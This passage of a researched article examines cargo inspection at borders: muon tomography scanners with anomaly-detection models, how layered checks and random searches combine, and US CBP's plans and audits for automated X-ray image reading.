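In the simplest method, software finds the point where a muon's incoming and outgoing paths come closest and places the deflection there. Repeating this for many muons builds a three-dimensional map of how strongly each part of the load scatters them. Zaher, Lay and colleagues (2025) use this method in *Optimization of a cosmic muon tomography scanner for cargo border control inspection*.

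A single muon provides very little information about the material it passes through. The typical deflection doubles if the muon has half the momentum, which this scanner doesn't measure, or if the material is four times as thick. The deflection is also random, so the software has to combine many muons before it can tell one material from another.

### Learning from simulated tanks

The researchers had too few real scans to train a model, so they simulated some. Each harmless scene contained one or two industrial tanks of an ordinary liquid such as water, diesel or rapeseed oil. A physics program simulated an hour of muons passing through each scene. GScan, an Estonian company in the project, then used its own software to turn the simulated measurements into three-dimensional maps. The training set had 147 scenes with one tank and 35 with two.

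The model processes each map as 258 horizontal slices. Like the auto-encoder in the early tests on empty containers, it learns to reconstruct images of harmless loads, and anything it can't reconstruct remains in the residual.

Muon scans are noisy everywhere, so the residual is never empty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a slice has 100 squares, each with an error of 1. An object that raises the error in one square to 6 lifts the average only to 1.05, so a harmless but noisier slice with an error of 1.2 everywhere would look more suspicious. The researchers therefore also tried a score for how unevenly the errors are spread, which compares the errors in each square with those in the whole slice. The noisy slice would score zero, and the slice with the object would stand out.

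The table gives the AUC for ranking simulated scenes with contraband above harmless ones. A coin toss would give 50%.

| Training scenes | Average error, one tank | Average error, two tanks | Unevenness, one tank | Unevenness, two tanks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tank | 98.3 | 37.9 | 89.8 | 74.3 |
| Two tanks | 43.8 | 59.3 | 89.7 | 75.0 |
| One tank, then two | 98.8 | 42.9 | 89.8 | 75.0 |

For models trained on scenes with one tank, the average error worked almost perfectly on one-tank scenes but did worse than a coin toss on scenes with two. The unevenness score was less accurate on one-tank scenes but much more accurate on two-tank scenes, though it still put about a quarter of the two-tank pairs in the wrong order. The two-tank test was small, with 7 harmless scenes and 20 with contraband. Pairing each harmless scene with each contraband scene gives 140 pairs, so the difference between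 74.3 and 75.0 is a single pair.

The results for individual slices show that the software is far from routine use. When set to catch 95% of the slices that contained part of the target, the best versions falsely flagged 20% of the other slices with one tank and 31% with two. At 20%, a harmless scan would have about 50 falsely flagged slices, so a port couldn't open a container whenever one slice was flagged. The port would need to know the false alarm rate for whole scans at a fixed threshold, which the study doesn't report.

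### Six scans of one bundle

The paper shows six real scans, two with one tank and four with two tanks. The contraband in all six was the same bundle of three handguns. The model had never trained on a real scan, but it marked the right place in both one-tank scans, despite some misalignment, and the right tank in the other four.

It's encouraging that a model trained only on simulations worked at all on real measurements. But six finds out of six are weak evidence about the detection rate, since software that found only 61% of such targets would still have a 5% chance of finding all six. The real scenes also copied the layouts used in training, while a container in ordinary trade might hold almost anything. And without real scans of harmless loads, the false alarm rate outside the simulation is unknown. In the simulated scans, the software sometimes drew outlines around noise and faulty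 pixels as well as the target. (GScan employs three of the nine authors.)

### An hour for one scan

About one muon a minute crosses each square centimetre of ground. The study's maps have cells 1 cm wide, so roughly 60 muons pass through each column of cells in an hour. If all the muons had the same momentum, 60 would be enough to estimate their typical deflection to within about 9%. In two minutes, only about two muons would pass through each column, and the error would be about 50%. Collecting 60 muons in two minutes would require cells about 5.5 cm wide, which is too coarse to show the shape of a small object.

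An X-ray scan has to take around 30 seconds to be economically viable, according to *Applications of Particle Accelerators* (2024). At that speed, one X-ray machine could scan 120 containers in the time the muon scanner took to scan one load. The muon images also covered only about 2 by 3 metres, which is less than a whole container.

Better design can shorten scans somewhat. Zaher and colleagues simulated a larger scanner with 48 panels around a six-metre container. Gaps between neighbouring panels lengthened the scan because useful muons escaped through them. Moving the layers within each panel further apart, up to about 20 cm, made the angle measurements more accurate and lost few muons. *Muon Imaging for Illicit Cargo Detection* (2025), another simulation study, expresses the hope that better analysis will bring long scans down to 10 or 15 minutes. The German Aerospace Center, a SilentBorder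 partner, gives a goal of two to five minutes in *Meet Sarah Barnes, expert in muon tomography*, and its researchers hope to see the first scanners in ports within five to ten years.

A muon scan can be much faster if it doesn't have to produce an image. *Rapid Muon Tomography for Border Security* (2025) simulated a check that compares a container's overall scattering and absorption with what the declared goods should produce, and reports that 10 to 20 seconds is enough to expose a discrepancy. About 38,000 muons cross a six-metre container in 15 seconds, which is enough for a precise average. But an average over the whole load reveals little about any small part of it, and the method works best when the container holds a single product.

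Ports could also scan several containers at once. Eramo, Barettin and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Smart Ports and Safe Borders* that scanning four or five together, along with other savings, could cut the inspection cycle by 60–80%, though they say this needs validation in real ports. If each scan takes an hour, scanning five at a time would still cover only five containers an hour.

Another possibility is to make more muons. In September 2026, Dobre, Ghenuche and colleagues reported in *Imaging with GeV muons produced via laser-wakefield-accelerated electrons* what they believe is the first imaging dominated by muons from a laser-driven source. They used one of the world's most powerful lasers, which fires at most once a minute, and had to put heavy shielding between the source and the sensors. Such a source would also add radiation at a port, and avoiding that is one of the main attractions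 of muon scanning.

For now, muon scanning makes more sense as a second check on a few containers than as a replacement for X-rays, because at an hour per load, one scanner could examine at most 24 loads a day.

### What a different measurement adds

Muon scattering depends on materials in a different way from X-ray attenuation, and a muon scanner locates the scattering in three dimensions. Two loads that look alike in an X-ray image may therefore look different in a muon map. There is no particular reason to expect a decoy computed to mislead an X-ray detector to mislead a muon detector too, and anyone trying to fool both would have to do it with one load. This is a good argument from physics, but no published experiment seems to have tested decoys against both scanners together.

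The size of the benefit is also unknown. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, an EU summary of the SilentBorder project, reports that conventional X-ray technology detects only 5–10% of illegal goods. Its footnote attributes the figure to undercover tests at US airports, which did not measure how many illegal goods a muon scanner would find in cargo after X-rays had missed them.

Customs services already have other ways to get different evidence. The most similar to the original scan is an X-ray from another angle. GAO reports that some US scanners take images from both sides, the top or the bottom of a vehicle. A second angle can separate objects that overlap in the first, but it uses the same physics and often the same software. Added equipment may also be incompatible with existing machines. CBP tested backscatter scanners for the undersides of vehicles next to its drive-through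 machines. They worked at two crossings, but at a third CBP removed both systems because equipment from different vendors couldn't operate together.

Comparing the load with its declaration adds evidence from outside the image, but software that does this still has to read the image. Dogs don't depend on the image because they respond to scent. There is little public evidence on how often dogs miss things at the border. GAO's 2019 audit *Land Ports of Entry* found that CBP had run 34 covert tests of dogs at land crossings over six years but had never analysed the results together.

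### From 9% to 30%

Suppose that an X-ray detector and a second check each miss 30% of the loads that contain contraband, and that officers search a load if either one flags it. Contraband then gets through only when both checks miss it:

share missed by both = share missed by the first × share of those that the second also misses

If the errors are independent, the second check misses 30% of what the first missed, so the combined miss rate is 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. If both checks fail on exactly the same loads, the second adds nothing and the combined miss rate stays at 30%.

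For two checks with these miss rates, the cases in between follow

share missed by both = 0.09 + 0.21r

where r is the correlation between the errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. A correlation of 0.5 gives 19.5%. The correlation can also be negative, if the second check does best on the loads where the first does worst. With these rates, the two checks could in principle miss nothing at all. An agency choosing a second sensor should therefore care less about its average miss rate than about its miss rate on loads that the first one gets wrong.

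The benefit also depends on the rule for combining the checks. The table adds a false alarm rate of 5% for each.

| | Search if either flags | Search only if both flag |
|---|---|---|
| Contraband missed, independent errors | 9% | 51% |
| Contraband missed, identical errors | 30% | 30% |
| False alarms, independent errors | 9.75% | 0.25% |

When CBP officers use a dog only to follow up a suspicious image, the arrangement is closer to the right-hand column. It avoids much unnecessary unloading, but the dog never checks a lorry that the image reader cleared unless the booth officer refers it for another reason. To reduce misses, a service has to send some cleared loads to the second check as well and accept more false alarms.

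### Why errors coincide

Two checks can fail together because some loads are hard for both. Suppose each check misses 10% of targets in easy loads and 50% in hard ones, and half of all loads are hard. Each check then misses 30% overall. If their errors were independent across all loads, the two checks together would miss 9% of targets. But even if the errors are independent only within each group, the checks together miss 1% in easy loads and 25% in hard ones, an average of 13%. A smuggler who always used hard loads would get 25% of targets past both checks.

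Shared training data has a similar effect. Two detectors trained on the same seizure records have no examples of hiding methods that officers have never discovered, and if some images are mislabelled, both learn the same mistakes. Buying the second detector from a different company doesn't help much if both companies trained on the same collection.

Shared assumptions can do as much damage, as the muon study shows. Its three models were trained on different sets of scenes, but all three failed on the two-tank layout when the researchers judged slices by average error. Their AUCs were 19%, 10% and 17%, so they usually ranked harmless slices above those with contraband. An agency that ran all three and trusted the majority would have been confidently wrong. All three were scored on the assumption that a larger average error means a more suspicious load. Switching to the unevenness score raised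 all three AUCs to at least 80%, with no new training data.

Even an X-ray detector and a muon detector could make the same errors if their developers trained both using the same idea of a normal load. People can also make the two checks less independent. An officer who already knows that the X-ray software cleared a container may look less carefully at the muon map, so it's better to record the muon reading before revealing the X-ray result.

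Testers can easily measure how often both checks miss the same load by running them on the same 200 loads that contain targets and recording both results for each load. If each check misses 60 loads, independent errors would produce about 18 joint misses and identical errors would produce 60. Each check's overall miss rate is 30% in both cases, so testers can't tell the cases apart from those rates alone.

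### Searching at random

All of these checks might miss the same load, and ordinary operations would not reveal the miss. Random physical searches are useful here because random selection can't share a blind spot with any software. Searching 1% of cleared loads finds, on average, at most 1% of the contraband that got through, so the searches are mainly useful for measuring how much the other checks miss.

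CBP does this with private cars. In a programme called COMPEX, a computer randomly selects vehicles that officers have already cleared, and officers inspect them thoroughly. GAO's 2019 audit explains how CBP uses the results to estimate the share of major violations it catches:

share caught = violations found / (violations found + estimated violations missed)

Suppose officers catch 100 violations and clear a million cars, and thorough searches of 10,000 cleared cars find two more violations. That suggests officers missed about 200 violations and caught 33% of the total (100 / 300). But with only two finds, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 80%.

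The searches also have to be random and thorough. GAO's *Customs and INS* (2001) reports an early estimate from the programme that customs officers caught 15.3% of serious violations at land borders in fiscal year 2000. GAO doubted that such figures were reliable. One airport inspector always picked people from the same queue, although there were two, and at a land crossing GAO watched inspectors examine a selected vehicle only briefly. Hasty searches make an agency look more effective than it is, because the violations they miss go uncounted.

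CBP considered extending COMPEX to commercial vehicles but decided against it. Officials told GAO that violations are less common in commercial vehicles, so a useful sample would have to be large, and that each search takes longer, so the programme would hold up trade. These are real drawbacks, but without such a programme CBP has no comparable estimate of what its cargo inspections miss, and no direct way to tell whether a new scanner or new software has reduced it.

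## The US border agency's move towards automated image reading

CBP is changing how it reads its scans, but it has no figure for how much smuggled cargo it misses. Since 1996, its officers have used large scanners mainly on vehicles that a colleague had already referred, so they usually had a reason to look at each image. Newer drive-through scanners also image ordinary traffic. Sabatino told Congress that officers scanned more than 17 million containers, rail wagons and vehicles in fiscal year 2025, or about 47,000 a day.

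In a 2021 law, Congress told CBP to plan for scanning every lorry, car and rail container that enters the country by land. According to GAO, CBP hopes to do this without many extra officers. That is possible only if each officer handles many more images or software handles some of them.

### Finished in 2022, in training in 2026

CBP set up a programme in 2019 to connect its previously separate scanners and add automation. Sandia National Laboratories was already working on the software. Sandia's slide deck *X-Ray Algorithms For X-Ray NII* describes anomaly and threat detection algorithms for several kinds of CBP scanner, developed with images of ordinary traffic, images of threats and synthetic images. Sandia completed an anomaly detector for the drive-through lorry scanners in about March 2022.

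CBP nevertheless sought more software from companies. After holding an industry day and releasing a draft, it published its final solicitation for anomaly detection algorithms on 14 April 2023 and gave companies two weeks to respond (CBP, 2023). Defense Daily's *CBP Releases Solicitation For NII Anomaly Detection Algorithms* reports that the software was meant to shorten examinations and reduce the officer hours they take.

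CBP used a streamlined procedure for buying innovative commercial products. Companies sent a written brief, and CBP could then invite them to give a presentation or demonstration. It judged each proposal on its own merits instead of comparing it with the others. This can bring in new suppliers quickly, but the procedure as CBP described it didn't require anyone to run the competing algorithms on the same images.

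GAO found that CBP awarded three contracts for algorithm development in 2023 and a fourth for an independent review of systems and design. Pangiam was one of the developers, as Bielby reported that December in *CBP selects Pangiam to develop anomaly detection algorithms* (2023).

More than two years later, Sabatino said that CBP still had algorithms deployed on the southwest border "that are in training", as quoted in the House Homeland Security Committee's *CBP, GAO Testify on Non-Intrusive Inspection Technology Implementation at Ports of Entry* (2026). She hoped they would eventually free up staff. On HSDF The Podcast, she spoke of "great results" from algorithms already in use, which is encouraging but not a measurement of their performance.

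On 29 April 2026, CBP issued a *Request for Information (RFI)* (2026) titled "Artificial Intelligence for Image Adjudication". (Several trade publications date it to 30 April.) The agency again asked the market for tools that find anomalies, modified vehicles and contraband, and that check loads against their manifests. This is close to what DHS asked contractors to build in 2023. The new request may mean that the first round fell short, or only that CBP wants to know what has improved since.

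The request does not commit CBP to buying anything. As of early December 2026, no contract or test result from it appears to be public. A lack of money is unlikely to be the obstacle, since Sabatino told Congress that CBP had set aside more than $1 billion from a 2025 law for scanners, artificial intelligence and related support.

### What would be left for the officer

At present, an officer in a command centre searches the whole image for anything odd. CBP wants software that divides the image into regions, highlights areas of interest and gives the officer a risk score, according to MeriTalk's *CBP Seeks AI/ML Tools to Speed Border Image Analysis*. The officer would then mainly judge what the software has marked instead of searching the image.

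Whether this catches more contraband depends on what happens to the items the software doesn't mark. If it marks a share s of hidden items, and the officer recognises a share a of the marked ones and b of the unmarked ones, then

share found = s · a + (1 − s) · b

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an officer working alone finds 70% of hidden items. With software, the officer recognises 95% of the items it marks but only 50% of those it misses, because unmarked areas now get a quicker look. If the software marks 80% of items, the officer finds 86% overall. If smugglers change how they pack and the software marks only 30%, the officer finds 63.5%, which is worse than working alone. The software must mark about 44% of items just to match the officer's unaided result. A test on ordinary traffic would show only the improvement, even though the same software could do harm once smugglers adapt.

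CBP describes its approach as "human-in-the-loop", but that doesn't necessarily mean an officer would look at every image. One of the request's objectives is to support officers' analysis of "higher-risk shipments", so software might still read images of other shipments on its own, as DHS envisaged in 2023. In written testimony, Sabatino also mentioned using artificial intelligence "to reduce manual image analysis".

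CBP has a workload problem. It plans to raise the share of cars it scans at the southwest border from 8% in fiscal year 2024 to 40%. If traffic and staff stayed the same, each officer would have a fifth as much time per image. Using software to do some of the sorting may well be better than having officers rush through every image.

MeriTalk reports that CBP wants to "reduce the average NII examination processing time" while scanning more vehicles. A vendor can achieve both by raising the alarm threshold, so that the software flags fewer images and officers finish sooner, but the software would then miss more concealed items. A speed target is therefore safe only alongside a detection target measured at the same threshold.

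### Scanners in storage

GAO, one of two watchdogs that have examined the programme, found that CBP scanned 27% of commercial vehicles and 8% of passenger vehicles at southwest border crossings in fiscal year 2024, up from 16% and 2% in fiscal year 2020. By February 2025, CBP was scanning 32% of commercial vehicles and about 9% of passenger vehicles, and 52 of the 153 large scanners planned for land crossings were fully operational.

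Construction was a bigger problem than the price of the machines. Between fiscal years 2020 and 2023, the estimated cost of buying a drive-through lorry scanner rose from $4.0 million to $4.3 million, while the estimated cost of installing one rose from $1.3 million to $4.1 million.

The DHS Office of Inspector General was more critical in *CBP's detection capabilities at U.S. ports of entry risk missing contraband* (2025). According to a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, CBP had installed 50 of the 150 large scanners bought from 2020 to 2024. Another 21 had arrived but weren't installed, 31 were still being built and 43 were in storage. CBP couldn't give the status of the other five. The scanners in storage were worth more than $96 million, according to the Latin Times.

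These counts overlap heavily with GAO's, so both describe the same problem. They are also becoming dated. Sabatino testified that CBP added 67 fixed scanners between the start of fiscal year 2024 and early December 2025, bringing its total at air, sea and land ports to 405.

Installed machines didn't always work either. The inspector general found that 166 of 361 large scanners along the border with Mexico had been out of order at some point between fiscal years 2019 and 2023, some for up to 344 days. FedScoop's *Powerful scanners to spot drugs, weapons at the border are stuck* reports that the inspector general partly blamed CBP's failure to follow department policy and write a deployment plan.

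The watchdogs also differ on how far to trust CBP's records. GAO checked the data for errors, questioned officials and judged the figures reliable enough to describe how the scanners perform. The inspector general found that CBP didn't accurately record how much its scanners were used or when they were down, and FedScoop reports that scanner data could differ from a port's official traffic count. GAO's scan rates for 2024 come from CBP officials. The rates almost certainly rose, since CBP installed dozens of new machines, but the exact percentages are less certain.

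### Three measures of uptime

Under DHS guidance, a programme's key performance parameters are its most important and non-negotiable requirements. CBP set three for its scanners in 2015. GAO found in 2025 that CBP had clearly defined and reported only one, the share of time that scanners are available. Another was to inspect all "high-risk" commercial vehicles and containers, but CBP had not clearly defined high risk. The last was to "maintain 100 percent inspection" of targeted containers, cargo and mail. Officials who joined the programme after these were set told GAO that they didn't know what this last requirement meant or how to measure it.

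GAO recommended that CBP define all three and report the results. According to GAO's follow-up on the audit, CBP instead replaced the two unclear ones.

| Set in 2015 | In use by 2026 |
|---|---|
| Scanners available 95% of the time | Availability |
| Inspect all high-risk commercial vehicles and containers | Average downtime |
| Maintain inspection of all targeted containers, cargo and mail | Average time between failures |

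All three now measure whether the machines are running. They aren't even three separate facts, because over a long period

availability = time between failures / (time between failures + downtime)

A scanner that runs for 380 hours between failures and then takes 20 hours to fix is available 380 / 400 = 95% of the time. Any two of running time, repair time and availability determine the third.

CBP's choice makes sense for maintenance. In fiscal year 2024, only 51% of its large scanners met the 95% availability target, and the average was 90%. Its newer maintenance contracts include penalties for missing the target, which is fair because both sides can check the number. Average downtime adds useful information, since one 20-day outage disrupts a port differently from 20 one-day outages.

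GAO closed its recommendation as implemented, explaining that the new measures would help assure CBP that its scanners are "working as intended". That assessment is too generous if the scanners are intended to find contraband, because a scanner that never broke down would meet all three requirements even if its software never flagged anything. The two abandoned measures concerned the cargo, but they only counted inspections, so they wouldn't have revealed this problem either. CBP has put the new measures into four maintenance contracts and a draft statement of work for its next purchase of large scanners. It could add a detection requirement to that purchase, or to a later one for software.

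### Nearly six hundred referrals for one seizure

Scan counts get a little closer to the goal, since a scanner can't detect anything in a vehicle that it never images. If smugglers were spread evenly through the traffic, the share of smuggled loads found by scanning would be

share found = share of vehicles scanned × detection rate

If officers scanned 27% of lorries with a hypothetical detection rate of 80%, they would find about 22% of contraband loads. They would find the same share if they scanned 70% of lorries with a detection rate of 31%, which is also hypothetical. CBP could therefore more than double its scanning and catch no more contraband if rushed officers or poor software missed more of what was in the images.

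Smugglers aren't spread evenly among the vehicles that officers scan, which makes the counts even harder to interpret. CBP told Congress that over 90% of drug seizures in fiscal years 2017 to 2021 came from scanning about 2% of passenger vehicles, all in secondary inspection. Seizure records can't show whether this is because officers were very good at choosing which cars to scan or because they seldom looked as closely at the other 98%.

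GAO's figures give a rough idea of the results when officers scan ordinary traffic. In fiscal year 2024, images from the scanners ahead of the booths led to almost 28,000 referrals of passenger vehicles and more than 15,000 of commercial vehicles. Between May 2024 and May 2025, the passenger-vehicle scanners were involved in 48 seizures and the commercial-vehicle scanners in 34.

| | Referrals, fiscal year 2024 | Seizures, May 2024 to May 2025 | Referrals per seizure |
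|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger vehicles | Almost 28,000 | 48 | About 580 |
| Commercial vehicles | More than 15,000 | 34 | About 440 |

These ratios are only estimates, because the two periods overlap only partly and a referral can uncover a problem without leading to a seizure. They still suggest that human readers already face the low base rates that make most software alarms wrong.

They also give software vendors a benchmark to beat. GAO's traffic figures imply that CBP scanned about 6 million passenger vehicles at the southwest border that year, so officers referred roughly one in 200. The true share is somewhat higher because the 6 million includes scans in secondary inspection. Software with a false alarm rate of 1% would flag about 60,000 of those vehicles, twice as many as the officers referred. Checking each flag on screen would be a modest amount of work for officers, but sending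 every flagged vehicle to secondary inspection would double the queue.

CBP also reports to Congress the weight of drugs it finds. Sabatino credited large scanners with finding 110,000 pounds of narcotics in fiscal year 2025. A single lorryload, like the methamphetamine found among decorative items, can weigh nearly 2,000 pounds, about as much as a thousand two-pound packages. The total weight would hardly change if software found the large loads but missed every small package.

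In a letter to CBP's commissioner, Senator Hassan (2026) asked what proportion of drug seizures in each of the past five years had involved scanners. That proportion would show how much officers rely on scanners, but not how many drug shipments the scanners fail to detect.

CBP would need to know what officers decided about each image and what any search found. GAO reports that the current stand-alone scanners can't attach an officer's decision to a scan. CBP is seeking a common viewer and data platform that would let officers read images from any scanner on one screen and link them to manifests and other records. If the platform also links each image to the search result, CBP could calculate the software's precision from everyday work and retrain it on its false alarms. That link may be as valuable as the algorithms, though CBP would still need to search cleared vehicles at random to measure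 misses.

### Does anyone have to hide something?

None of the public requirements clearly obliges a vendor to show that its software can find goods that somebody has deliberately hidden from it. The 2023 statement of work comes closest, because it calls for adaptation to adversaries and requires four counts. But a vendor can calculate those counts from any set of images, including images of everyday traffic in which nobody has hidden anything.

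In its 2026 request, CBP asks for performance figures on anomalies, manifest checks, vehicle modifications such as "concealment locations", and contraband, according to Washington Technology. Hidden compartments are a form of deliberate concealment, but a vendor could answer with images of compartments that officers have already found. Neither the notice nor press accounts of the request mention a test in which an independent team packs the loads.

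CBP may require such tests without disclosing it. Officials have good reason to keep the details secret, and the inspector general's public report on the scanners is redacted. But CBP could keep the test loads secret and still announce that vendors must pass a test against deliberate concealment, run by people who don't work for them. It could also publish the overall detection and false alarm rates. Congress would learn far more from those rates than from uptime, and they would be of very little use to a smuggler.

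The software CBP wants would be well suited to a test like this, because the agency has asked for separate algorithms that plug into its own data systems rather than a vendor's complete platform. It could run several vendors' algorithms on the same scans of deliberately packed loads, using the kind of protocol set out earlier for decoys, and replace one that did badly. But if CBP used one algorithm everywhere, a hiding method that defeated it at one port would probably work at others with similar scanners.

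CBP also has a legal duty to carry out risk-based covert tests of its operations, under a 2015 law cited in DHS OIG's *CBP Needs a Comprehensive Process for Conducting Covert Testing and Resolving Vulnerabilities* (2020). The audit found the testing poorly organised. HSToday reports that the two groups responsible didn't use risk assessments or work with intelligence partners to plan their tests, and that CBP didn't use the results to fix weaknesses or share the lessons widely.

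A covert test covers the whole inspection, including the paperwork, the booth officer and any dog. If the test goods get through, the outcome alone doesn't show whether the software missed them or an officer dismissed its warning. If the goods are found, the reason may be an officer's suspicion rather than the software. CBP could get a separate result for the software at little cost by saving the scan and the software's score from each test. However, a useful detection rate would require many tests. CBP ran 34 tests on its dogs over six years. With that many, a measured detection rate of 70% would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.
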